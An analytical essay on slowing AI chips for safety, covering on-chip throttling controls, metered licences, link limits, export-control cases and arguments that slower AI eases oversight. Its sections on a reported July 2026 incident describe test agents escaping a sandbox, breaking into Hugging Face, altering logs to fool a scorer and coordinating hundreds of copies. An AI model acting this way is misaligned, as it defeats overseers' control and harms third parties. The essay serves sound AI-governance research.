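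Slowing a chip is meant to be a middle option between software safeguards, which a capable model might get around, and a kill switch, which would also stop all the harmless work on the chip. Ma and Forzani argue that the slowdown should be adjustable to match the level of suspicion, because people often can't be sure whether a model is dangerous.

The design does not specify who or what would decide when to throttle the chip. A circuit on the chip could classify the model's behaviour, but this would depend on progress in interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a cryptographically signed command. An adversary who can't forge the command might still block it, and the chip would then keep running at full speed.

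### Four controls in the memory system

Ma and Forzani used AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU one clock cycle at a time, to model an NVIDIA A100. In their main tests, they ran two matrix multiplications, one typical of prefill (reading the prompt) and one typical of decode (writing the answer). They tried ten controls, each of which either cut a resource in steps to an eighth of its normal level or raised a delay to eight times normal, and measured how long the work took.

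They chose four controls, which act on two kinds of memory inside the chip. The L2 cache keeps recently used data for all the cores, so they don't have to fetch it again from the much slower main memory. Shared memory is a smaller, faster store inside each core.

The cache-size control makes the L2 cache smaller. Each piece of data can normally go in any of 16 slots, and the control closes some of them to new data. This slows prefill, which uses the same data many times and now has to keep fetching it from main memory. It hardly slows decode, which uses most of its data only once per token.

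The latency control holds each request to the L2 cache for a set number of clock cycles. This slows decode more than prefill, because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait for data during prefill, but little during decode.

The bandwidth control limits how often the L2 cache can send a reply. It is a token bucket with one permit for each reply.

The shared-memory control works inside the cores. Shared memory has 32 banks, which can normally all serve requests in the same clock cycle. The control groups the banks and lets only one bank in each group serve a request at a time.

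| Control at its strongest setting | Fall in prefill speed | Fall in decode speed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size, one-eighth | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache latency, eight times normal | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache bandwidth, one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access, one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

An 80% fall in speed makes work take five times as long. If a request normally needs one second of prefill and nine seconds of decode, it would take about 14 seconds with the smallest cache and about 46 seconds with the longest cache delay. An authority would therefore need the latency control to slow an agent that writes long answers. The cache-size control would suit a system that reads long documents and writes short summaries.

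Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network cut prefill speed even more, by 87%, but it was much less selective because it also cut decode speed by 59%.

The controls are less useful for small adjustments than they appear in the table. Performance falls steadily as the cache delay grows, but shrinking the cache has little effect until the program's data no longer fits, and then performance drops sharply.

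The best control also depends on the batch size, which is the number of tokens the chip processes together. Ma and Forzani found that the latency control worked best on small batches and the other three on large ones, with the changeover between 512 and 1,024 tokens. The latency control might therefore barely slow a busy service that batches many users' requests, even during decode, and the authority would have to use the others.

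Combining two controls usually slows a chip less than their separate effects would predict. For example, two controls that each halve the speed would together leave a quarter of it if they acted independently. Most pairs left more speed than predicted because both controls restricted the same flow of data. An exception was a smaller cache combined with slower main memory, which slowed prefill more than predicted because the smaller cache sends more requests to the slowed memory.

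### Cost and response time

Engineers measure the size of a small addition to a chip partly in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Ma and Forzani estimate that the cache-size control would need 5,120 flip-flops, the latency control 10,680, the bandwidth control 10,400 and the shared-memory control none. All four would need about 26,000, which is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. They kept the additions small by adapting circuits that chip designers already use for other purposes. Intel's server CPUs, for example, can already close off part of a cache to some programs.

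The estimate for the latency control looks too low. It includes only enough storage for each of the cache's 40 banks to hold one waiting request. A request that waits 1,000 cycles would block the requests behind it, so the control would also limit bandwidth and would probably slow prefill by much more than 3%. A bank that could delay many requests at once would need much more storage, though perhaps still a small amount for the whole chip.

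The controls change setting in one clock cycle, but the program takes longer to settle at its new speed. In tests on prefill, it took about 5,000 cycles with the shared-memory control at its strongest setting and 5,000 to 7,000 with the bandwidth control. It took about 80,000 with the cache-size control, because the chip can keep using data already in the closed slots.

The paper equates 80,000 cycles with about 50 milliseconds on an A100 running at 1,410 MHz, but the correct figure is about 57 microseconds (80,000 divided by 1.41 billion cycles per second). The throttle would therefore settle roughly a thousand times faster than the paper claims. A model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so any of these controls would settle well before the next token appeared. Detecting a problem and checking the signature on a command would probably take much longer than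 the controls take to settle.

The same tests suggest that the real cache-size control may be weaker than the 80% figure implies. After the strongest cut, the simulated chip completed about 1,600 instructions per cycle with the cache-size control and about 1,000 with the shared-memory control. Based on the earlier results, the cache-size control should have slowed the chip more. A possible reason for the mismatch is that the earlier tests gave the simulated chip a smaller cache, while these used the proposed circuit, which leaves old data available.

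### How selective the controls are

To test whether the throttle would also slow the chip's other work, Ma and Forzani ran six of NVIDIA's sample programs, including scientific computing, graphics and data-format conversion. The three L2 controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language-model work. The shared-memory control also spared most of them, but it badly slowed a wave simulation that relies on shared memory. Switching off cores, the simplest alternative, slowed nearly everything.

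This is good evidence that the controls can separate language-model work from some other GPU work. But the test covered only six small example programs, and none of them was another kind of AI. An image-recognition model or a large scientific simulation that multiplies big matrices might slow down as much as a chatbot.

The controls can't slow only the harmful uses of a language model, because harmless uses involve the same matrix multiplications. If a GPU is answering 32 users in one batch and one of them is planning a cyberattack, throttling slows all 32. The shared-memory control could in principle apply to only some of the cores, but one batch normally runs across many cores. An operator could move the suspicious user to a separate GPU before throttling it, but anyone able to do that could also cut off the user's access.

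### Weaknesses in the evidence

Nobody has built a chip with these controls. Ma and Forzani estimated complete inference runs by adding up the simulated running times of the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The results followed the same pattern as those for the two single multiplications.

The latency control had much less effect on decode attention, the operation in which the model draws on the earlier text. Attention took only a small share of the time in these tests, where the text was at most 4,096 tokens long. Agents often keep records many times longer, and attention then makes up more of the work. The latency control may therefore be weakest against the long-running agents that most worry safety researchers.

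The design also treats slower output as lower capability, but a slower agent can still finish the same work. The simulated network attack that took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours would take a little over three days at a fifth of normal speed, if the agent spent all of the 15.4 hours waiting for the model. The extra days could help someone stop the attack only if someone is watching, and the simulations did not test this.

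Ma and Forzani claim that software can't get around the throttle, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware and an AI that rewrote them could recover only a little speed. That is plausible for an agent suddenly throttled mid-task. It is less convincing for a permanent limit, because a developer with months to prepare can redesign the model as well as the software. An adversary could also move the work to another chip.

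These controls can't replace a power cap either. Ma and Forzani did not measure power, but a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data will probably draw less of it. However, each answer takes longer, and the chip draws its fixed power the whole time. A smaller cache also causes more reads from main memory. The energy used per answer could therefore easily rise, as it did when a severe power cap slowed the Blackwell GPUs.

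### Licences that run out

The Princeton design fails if an adversary blocks the command to throttle. A metered licence avoids this problem by making the slow state the default. O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts: a signed message that permits a certain amount of work (the licence), a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

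The chip has to check each licence for a valid signature, so that the owner can't forge one. It also has to check that the serial number is higher than the last, so that the owner can't reuse an old licence, and that the licence carries the chip's own number, so that one licence can't unlock many chips. However, someone who can tamper with the meter or the throttling action can get around the limit without a fake licence.

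*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms of this general kind. In a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a server CPU. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a quota of FLOPs and letting a national regulator or treaty body decide whether to renew the quota.

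A quota limits the total amount of computation, but it limits the rate only if it is renewed at fixed times. An H200 at peak speed does about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A daily licence for a tenth of that would hold the chip to a tenth of its peak speed on average, but the owner could still use the whole allowance at full speed in 2.4 hours. Shorter licences would shorten these bursts, but the chip would have to contact the regulator more often.

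O'Gara and colleagues list joules as one possible unit for metering a licence, which would put an energy budget inside the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes counting clock cycles, because every AI chip already keeps track of them. But an owner could get more output from a licence metered in cycles by slowing the clock. In the H200 experiments, small models usually lost about 1% of their decode speed when the clock ran at 40% of its top setting. At that setting, the same number of core clock cycles would produce about two and a half times as many tokens. It would be harder to gain extra output this way if the meter counted arithmetic operations or bytes read from memory.

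The clock-cycle design was meant for the simpler job of switching chips on or off to enforce export rules. The goal was to have it ready within a year, ideally as a firmware update for chips already sold. Mechanisms that need new circuits would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. If work began now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

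### Speed limits and restricted links

Keep the Future Human proposes a speed limit on inference. A "governor", by default the company selling the chips, would set the limit. The paper suggests enforcing it by restricting which chips can connect to each other, or "by more sophisticated means", which could include the Princeton controls.

Restricting connections can slow a model because large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published a calculation that shows how strong the effect can be. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, consider a system in which each chip holds one "expert", a section of the model that handles only some of the tokens. Each of the model's 61 layers has to send about 6 megabytes out of a chip and back for each batch. To keep the chips busy, the system works on two batches in turn, so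 each layer takes twice the transfer time:

time per token = 61 × 2 × (6.05 megabytes / link speed)

A token takes 14.8 milliseconds over a fast network between servers, which runs at 50 gigabytes per second, so each user gets at most 67 tokens per second. The 900-gigabyte-per-second links inside NVIDIA's GB200 racks raise the limit to about 1,200. Real systems are slower than these theoretical maximums.

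O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to impose such a restriction. A "fixed set" lets chips within a group, or pod, communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. An "adjustable cap" limits how many other chips each chip may connect to, and a regulator can change the limit later. Ansari mentions a proposal to limit traffic leaving a pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Under the same formula, a model spread across such pods could write only about 1.4 tokens per second.

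The owner would get around a limit on links between pods by running the whole model inside one pod. Zhao and colleagues report that all of DeepSeek-V3 can run on a $10,000 server with a single consumer GPU, at nearly 20 tokens per second. The limit would do more to hinder training, which uses far more chips. But companies have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, and a few compromised chips could connect pods that are supposed to be separate.

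These mechanisms are at an early stage. Ansari says on-chip meters and off-switches need further research, and calls limits built into the links between chips speculative. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the readiness of hardware restrictions in general as "low", the grade they give to ideas without a working prototype.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

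NVIDIA has already sold a chip that detected one kind of work and slowed it down. In early 2021, miners were buying large numbers of its gaming cards to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they received for doing repetitive calculations. NVIDIA wanted to keep some cards for gamers, so it designed the GeForce RTX 3060 to mine Ethereum at half speed. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes the limiter as essentially a software security system.

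The limit relied on a check between the card's chip, its built-in firmware and the driver, the software that lets a computer use the card. About a month after the launch, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver containing internal development code that removed the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but people could still share copies. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* called the limiter "now almost irrelevant". Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the original reason for the limit.

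NVIDIA's engineers had a way to turn the limiter off, and it became public by mistake, so nobody had to break the chip's security. Any company that builds a throttle will want a similar override for testing and repairs. The Princeton design has no software interface, so a faulty driver could not disable it. But if a signed command controls the throttle, whoever obtains the signing key can remove the limit on every chip that accepts that key.

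Ethereum mining was also easier for the limiter to detect than harmful AI use would be for a throttle. Mining always ran the same well-known calculation, so NVIDIA could identify it without judging what the user intended. An AI model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is writing malicious code or legitimate code.

### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market with a limit that owners couldn't remove by installing a new driver. The H800 did the arithmetic used in AI as fast as the H100, but its NVLink connections, which join the GPUs inside a server, ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

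DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of these chips. Zhao and colleagues, who work at the company, describe the model's performance as state of the art.

DeepSeek reduced the effect of the H800's slower links mainly by having the chips calculate while data was in transit. In a hypothetical training step, calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the data transfer takes 4 milliseconds at the H100's link speed or 9 at the H800's. If the chip has to wait for the transfer, the step takes 14 milliseconds on the H100 and 19 on the H800, which is 36% longer. If the transfer happens during the calculation, the step takes 10 milliseconds on either chip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes most of the traffic between chips as "fully hidden" in this way.

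The company also avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each multiplication among several GPUs and so depends heavily on fast links. It sent some of the data in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halved the traffic for that data. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs.

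The limit on NVLink had little effect as long as the transfers fitted into the time that the chips spent calculating, just as a power cap has little effect if it is set above what a chip draws. With a much lower limit, the transfers would have been harder to fit into that time. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody knows how much the restriction slowed training. Most of its methods also save money on unrestricted chips, so it might have adopted many of them anyway.

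Still, the case weakens the claim that software can recover very little of the performance lost when one of a chip's resources is reduced. DeepSeek-V3 also compresses the stored data that it rereads for each new token. This data takes up about 70 kilobytes per token of text, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Similar redesigns could reduce the effect of some limits on memory. A sudden throttle may remain effective for hours or days, because an AI agent slowed partway through a task can't retrain itself, but developers have time to design around a permanent one.

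The US government closed this gap in October 2023, when it stopped using link speed as a test and brought the H800 under its controls. Companies could still use the chips they already had. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek served its models to users on H800s, with each chip processing about 4,000 new prompt tokens per second. The paper is mainly about running the same models on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer.

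The American government has since moved towards supervised sales. It used to refuse export licences for some chips just below the most advanced, but now considers applications case by case. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), total shipments of such a chip to China may not exceed half of those to equivalent American users, and sellers must check who the final customer is. These rules limit how many chips a country can buy, but the chips run at full speed.

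## Arguments that a slower AI is a safer AI

A chip that runs AI slowly makes people safer only if slower AI is less dangerous. The case that it is predates today's chatbots and is based mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

### Speed, quality and numbers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a machine could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together outperform any existing system by a wide margin. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares the advantage of a quality superintelligence over people to that of people over other animals.

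A throttle directly reduces only speed. Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so a slow but brilliant system might design a fast one. Anyone using a throttle would therefore also have to keep the system off other hardware.

### Artificial Stupidity

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed deliberately giving machines human limits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Programmers already made chatbots make typing errors to seem human, and had video-game enemies miss their first shot to give the player a chance. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to use the same approach for safety, by restricting resources such as memory, clock speed and electricity.

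"Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity" (2018) suggested capping a machine's operations per second at the human brain's maximum, which Bostrom had estimated at no more than 10^17. It considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because a machine could then hold roughly all of English Wikipedia. The machine's working memory would hold only two or three items at a time, and it would take longer to decide when it had more options, as people do.

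By current standards, the storage limit is much stricter than the speed limit. The speed limit of 10^17 operations per second is about the peak speed of 100 H200s. DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 4 trillion operations per second to write 50 tokens per second for one user, about 1/27,000 of the limit. But its 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, so the storage limit would rule it out.

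Trazzi and Yampolskiy call hardware limits alone "insufficient". A machine could think at human speed and still be much smarter than any human. It might get more out of each operation than the brain does, since the brain did not evolve to be an efficient computer. It could also buy more computing power online.

They therefore add limits in software, including human biases. One is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long projects will take, which is supposed to stop the machine from planning a successful takeover. This bias would presumably also spoil the machine's plans for useful projects. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a machine this constrained might not be generally intelligent, and that their approach can't produce a safe superintelligence.

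### A brilliant machine that thinks slowly

The forum post *Slowed ASI* takes the opposite approach to quality. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) It would let the machine be as clever as possible and make it slow instead, based on a simple formula:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

If quality goes up and the other two factors come down by at least as much, total intelligence doesn't rise. The post imagines a plant that produces a theory as good as relativity, but takes 30 to 40 years instead of Einstein's ten. People would get the theory and have plenty of time to watch the plant.

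The post suggests building the machine from DNA or chemical reactions instead of silicon, so that nobody could speed it up. According to the post, however, training would probably begin on ordinary fast chips, and the system would move to the slow machine later. A fast version would therefore exist for a while, and anyone who kept a copy could run it at full speed.

The formula is hard to use because nobody has a scale on which quality can double. It also treats the three factors as interchangeable, but a very clever system may find a plan that a less clever one would never find at any speed. Similarly, the 40 years the plant took to produce its theory wouldn't make the theory any easier for physicists to check. If the plant had designed a dangerous machine, they might not recognise the danger until somebody built it. Extra time helps overseers only when they can understand what the system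 is doing as it works.

### Time to intervene

The most persuasive argument for slowing AI is about actions and doesn't need a measure of intelligence. It has four premises:

1. An AI system needs many steps to cause serious harm.
2. Some of the early steps leave evidence that overseers can recognise.
3. Overseers need a certain amount of clock time to notice the evidence, decide what to do and act.
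4. A throttle lengthens the time between the system's steps without lengthening the time that overseers need.

If all four are true, a throttled system gets less done before someone stops it.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the argument with real dates. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

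At one-fifth speed, the three-day attack would have lasted fifteen days, until 25 July. OpenAI identified the source on 20 July, a week after the actual attack ended, so it would have had a chance to stop the slower one.

According to the hourly record, the attack took 59 hours, from the agents' first preparations on 11 July to their last recorded action on 13 July. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the evening of 19 July. At one-fifth speed, the agents would have got through about the first 41 hours of the attack by then. The shutdown would have begun after they gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, but before they downloaded its private source code.

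These figures overstate the delay, because the agents must have spent some of their time waiting for other computers, and throttling the model would not slow those computers.

### When the alarm depends on the attack

The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have noticed the problem on the same date. But the alert that started its investigation on 19 July came from unusual activity by its own agents. Slower agents would probably have triggered it later.

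Suppose the agents do d hours of work, measured at full speed, before they leave enough traces for someone to detect them. The overseers then take R hours to stop them. If the agents run at a fraction s of full speed, the work they have completed when they are stopped is

d + sR

The throttle reduces only the second term. If d is longer than the whole attack, no amount of slowing will prevent it.

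For Hugging Face, the answer depends on when it detected the attack, and the accounts conflict. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would make d about 11 hours and R about 48 hours. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week". If that means the start of Monday 13 July, d was about 45 hours and R about 14 hours.

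| When Hugging Face detected the attack | Work completed at full speed | Work completed at one-fifth speed |
|---|---|---|
| Two days before it ended | 59 hours | 21 hours |
| At the start of Monday 13 July | 59 hours | 48 hours |

If the agents had run at one-fifth speed, Hugging Face would, with the earlier detection, have cut them off about five and a half hours after they gained administrator access to its servers. With the later detection, the agents would already have taken the source code, and the throttle would have achieved little.

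OpenAI's own response on 19 July is stronger evidence for slowing AI systems. Its monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a server and created an administrator account. The first of these steps came 160 minutes after the alert. At one-fifth speed, the agents would have done only 67 minutes' worth of work before responders began stopping the tests, too little to reach any of these steps.

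In an earlier episode, however, the agents' speed may have helped expose a break-in. Agents gained control of an internal OpenAI software server on 26 June. On 4 July, they overloaded it so badly that it stopped working, and responders discovered the full extent of the break-in while repairing it. Slower agents might not have overloaded the server, and the break-in could have gone unnoticed for longer.

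Extra time also doesn't help if nobody acts. A monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to the hacking tests, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Several security tools at Hugging Face detected signs of the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A slower attack could have given analysts time to connect the signs, but it could also have spread the signs so far apart in time that they looked like ordinary noise.

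Scheduled checks avoid much of this problem. If someone inspects the logs every morning, agents running at one-fifth speed get only a fifth as much done between inspections, however few alarms they set off. A throttle therefore works better with regular audits than with alarms triggered by bursts of activity.

### Ways around a slower system

Slowing a system does not make it less intelligent, so it may be just as good at hiding what it does. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how the agents altered records of their own actions to keep the test's automatic scorer from catching them cheating. A system that hides its traces well increases d, which a throttle does not reduce. *Slowed ASI* replies that people could watch a slow enough system and intervene when necessary. That works if they can recognise a harmful step,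 so the argument is more convincing for a break-in than for a subtle flaw in a scientific design.

Many slow copies can also replace one fast system. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents used "their concurrency and parallelism to move quite rapidly". Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, only about 25 for each of the 700 agents, so the attack was evidently fast in large part because so many agents took part.

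A cap on the copies' combined computation would deal with this. Even without one, extra copies can't shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The agents needed stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, and access to those servers to take the source code. If 20 of the attack's 59 hours consisted of such steps, those steps would take 100 hours at one-fifth speed, no matter how many copies were working.

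A system without a deadline can keep trying until it succeeds, but delay still helps if defenders use it to change passwords, repair software or replace the model. After the July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the agents' known routes, but the agents were back on the internet within two days. At one-fifth speed, the same work would have taken them about ten days. OpenAI would have had more time to find the remaining holes, though only if it had known to keep looking.

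A limit on total computation may curb this kind of persistence better than a limit on speed. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a large allowance of time and reasoning tokens. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the hardest 22%. A token budget would have ended some of those attempts, whereas a slower clock would have let them all continue.

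Some harmful acts take very little computation. On 11 July, the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35, and three minutes later a server returned confidential information. At one-fifth speed, that would have taken fifteen minutes, early on a Saturday morning. However, about 19 hours before the upload, the agents had found the login credentials they used. Slowing the agents would have stretched that gap to nearly four days, long enough for someone to revoke the credentials if they had noticed the problem. This argument for slowing AI doesn't apply to a single harmful answer to a user's question, which has no such gap.

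Users annoyed by a speed limit may also leave a service for a faster rival. Hugging Face had good reason to make a similar switch when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the attack records looked like an attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, which it could run on its own computers.

A law could apply the limit to every provider. A developer could also start by slowing its own dangerous tests, where it has no customers to lose. The July agents were running in such a test.

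The argument works only if the attacker becomes slower relative to the people and tools monitoring it. Hugging Face's investigation used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. If a rule had slowed the defenders' AI as well as the attackers', R would also have grown, and much of the benefit would have disappeared.

### Pausing only at important decisions

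The AI researcher John Schulman proposed a more targeted delay in a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He would train AI systems to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, a requirement he calls a leash. The person approving it would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, and the AI might quiz them to check that they do.

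Suppose an agent's job takes 1,000 steps of one minute each, and ten of them are important. Running the whole job at one-fifth speed adds about 67 hours. Stopping for a half-hour discussion before each important step adds five hours and focuses human attention on those steps. For a cooperative system, requiring approval for the important steps is clearly better than slowing the whole job.

A rule that an AI must ask permission before certain actions depends on the AI to follow it. An agent that alters records of its own actions can't be relied on to ask before a break-in. A throttle built into a chip works whether or not the agent cooperates. Some approval rules could also work without the agent's cooperation if a separate system held the passwords and released them only after a person agreed. That would cover payments and logins better than a long series of individually harmless steps.

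Schulman expects strong pressure to drop the leash because it slows work down. He worries most that regulators would use it to stop AI from doing jobs it could do well. He compares this to New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them.

### How much people can review

Slowing everything and pausing at decisions both depend on people using the extra time well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) that 802 developers at a software company made between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI.

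The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI grew from about 19% to 84%, and the company eventually let some changes through without human approval.

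The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is good evidence for the premise that human oversight does not speed up to match AI. It also suggests a problem with Schulman's proposal, since people who receive too many requests may approve them without much thought.

The company would have had to cut the flow of changes by about half to bring the load per reviewer back to its old level. Even then, about three in five changes would get no written comment if reviewers returned to their old habits. A throttle can give reviewers more time for each decision, but the company would still have to make them use the extra time.

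This company faced the pressure to avoid a throttle that Schulman predicted. It wanted more output and gave its developers AI tools without token limits, so when human review became the bottleneck, it sent work around the reviewers.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. But this measure misses many faults, and AI-written changes at one company are a poor guide to how well people would catch an agent that was trying to deceive them.

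### An experiment that could test the argument

Without an experiment, the time-for-oversight argument shows only that slowing an attacker reduces the damage if overseers detect the attack before it is complete and need a fixed amount of time to stop it. Reasoning alone can't determine the values of d and R, or whether agents that know they are slow would behave differently, perhaps by choosing quieter methods or recruiting more copies.

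A comment under *Slowed ASI* suggests an initial test of whether a weaker, faster model can supervise a stronger, slower one on a task it couldn't supervise at equal speed. This would measure whether speed can make up for lower ability, but it leaves out the human delays that are central to the argument.

A fuller test could use a simulated company network like AISI's, with defenders added. An agent would do ordinary office work while secretly trying to steal a particular file. Researchers would randomly assign it to run at full speed, at one-fifth speed, or at full speed with human approval for important actions. The approvals would add the same total delay as the throttle. Some trials would run five times as many copies of the slowed agent, and others would slow the defenders' AI tools as well.

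The researchers would record how often the defenders protected the file, how much ordinary work the agent finished, and how much of the attack it had completed at the first alert and when the defenders stopped it. If the slowed agent had got as far by the first alert as the unslowed one, throttling would help only after detection, as the formula predicts. If it had got further, its slowness would be helping it avoid detection. If it had got less far, people would be using the extra time to look, and the case for throttling would be stronger than the formula implies. The approval group would show whether the same delay protects the file better when it comes only at important decisions.

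## Legal limits on computing speed and models of their effects

Some advocates want governments to limit computing by law. Anthony Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* comes closest to a speed limit. It would cap all the computation behind any model output at 10^27 FLOP, and a running system's speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments would ban any system above either cap until an international agreement lifted it.

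### What counts towards the caps

Aguirre's total includes every computation whose result could have changed the output. If the training data included AI-written text, the count goes back to the point where a person significantly changed the material.

The rules in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human close a loophole called distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, uses another 10^26 to have it write practice problems, and then trains a small model on those problems with 10^25. The last step uses only 1% of the cap, but the rules count all three steps, so the small model counts as 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 91% of the cap.

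Aguirre's proposal has other gaps. Failed training runs don't count if people decide to discard them, so a developer could try twenty and report one. The proposal does not define how much human editing makes a significant change. Developers also train on web text, some of it written by rivals' chatbots, and they can't know how much computation went into those chatbots. Aguirre would start by requiring good-faith quarterly estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, then tighten the rules until every output carries a cryptographically attested total.

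Aguirre chose to cap computation for the usual reasons: regulators can measure it and the chips are scarce. He treats it as a rough stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. He concedes that the caps would not solve AI governance in general and that people would object to the monitoring on privacy grounds. Faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, and better algorithms could make the caps too loose or even irrelevant.

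### 100,000 chips and 70 megawatts

At about 10^15 FLOP/s and 700 watts per chip, the rate cap is equal to about 100,000 H100s or H200s, which together draw 70 megawatts. In general,

power = computing rate / operations per joule

and these chips do about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. If a new chip did twice as many, a system at the cap would need only 35 megawatts. A law that fixed the power at 70 megawatts instead would now allow 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A power limit therefore loosens with every generation of chips, while a limit in FLOP/s stays where it is.

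The conversion also depends on the number format. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. A B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so his B200 figure presumably counts 4-bit operations, which are much faster. A system of B200s would reach the cap with 10,000 chips and 10 megawatts if 4-bit operations were counted, or about 44,000 chips and 44 megawatts if 16-bit operations were counted. If a law did not specify the format, the size of the system it allowed would be uncertain by a factor of more than four.

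A legal cap would also have to say whether it applies to the operations that chips could perform or those they do perform. Aguirre's definition counts actual operations, but he suggests using the cluster's total speed as an approximation. Chips that spend most of their time waiting for memory perform far fewer operations than they could. A system whose chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed could use a million of them and stay within a cap on actual operations.

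FLOP counts may miss some hardware altogether. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, compute only when a signal arrives, and much of their work is not counted as FLOP. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) recommends measuring these chips' energy and delay per token instead. A limit on energy might be easier to apply to them than a limit on computation.

### Would the rate cap slow anything?

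Aguirre originally wanted a speed limit to preserve human oversight, arguing in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) that people can't stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs far faster than they do. Leaked details of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, suggested that it used 560 trillion operations per token. He estimated that about seven tokens per second would keep up with human thought. At that rate, GPT-4 would use roughly 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. His example cutoff was 10^16 FLOP/s, or about ten H100s.

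The 2025 cap is 10,000 times higher and would let a single copy of a model run far faster than a human. DeepSeek calculated a ceiling of about 1,200 tokens per second with the fastest chip links, around 170 times Aguirre's human pace. DeepSeek-V3 would need less than a millionth of the cap to write at that speed for one user.

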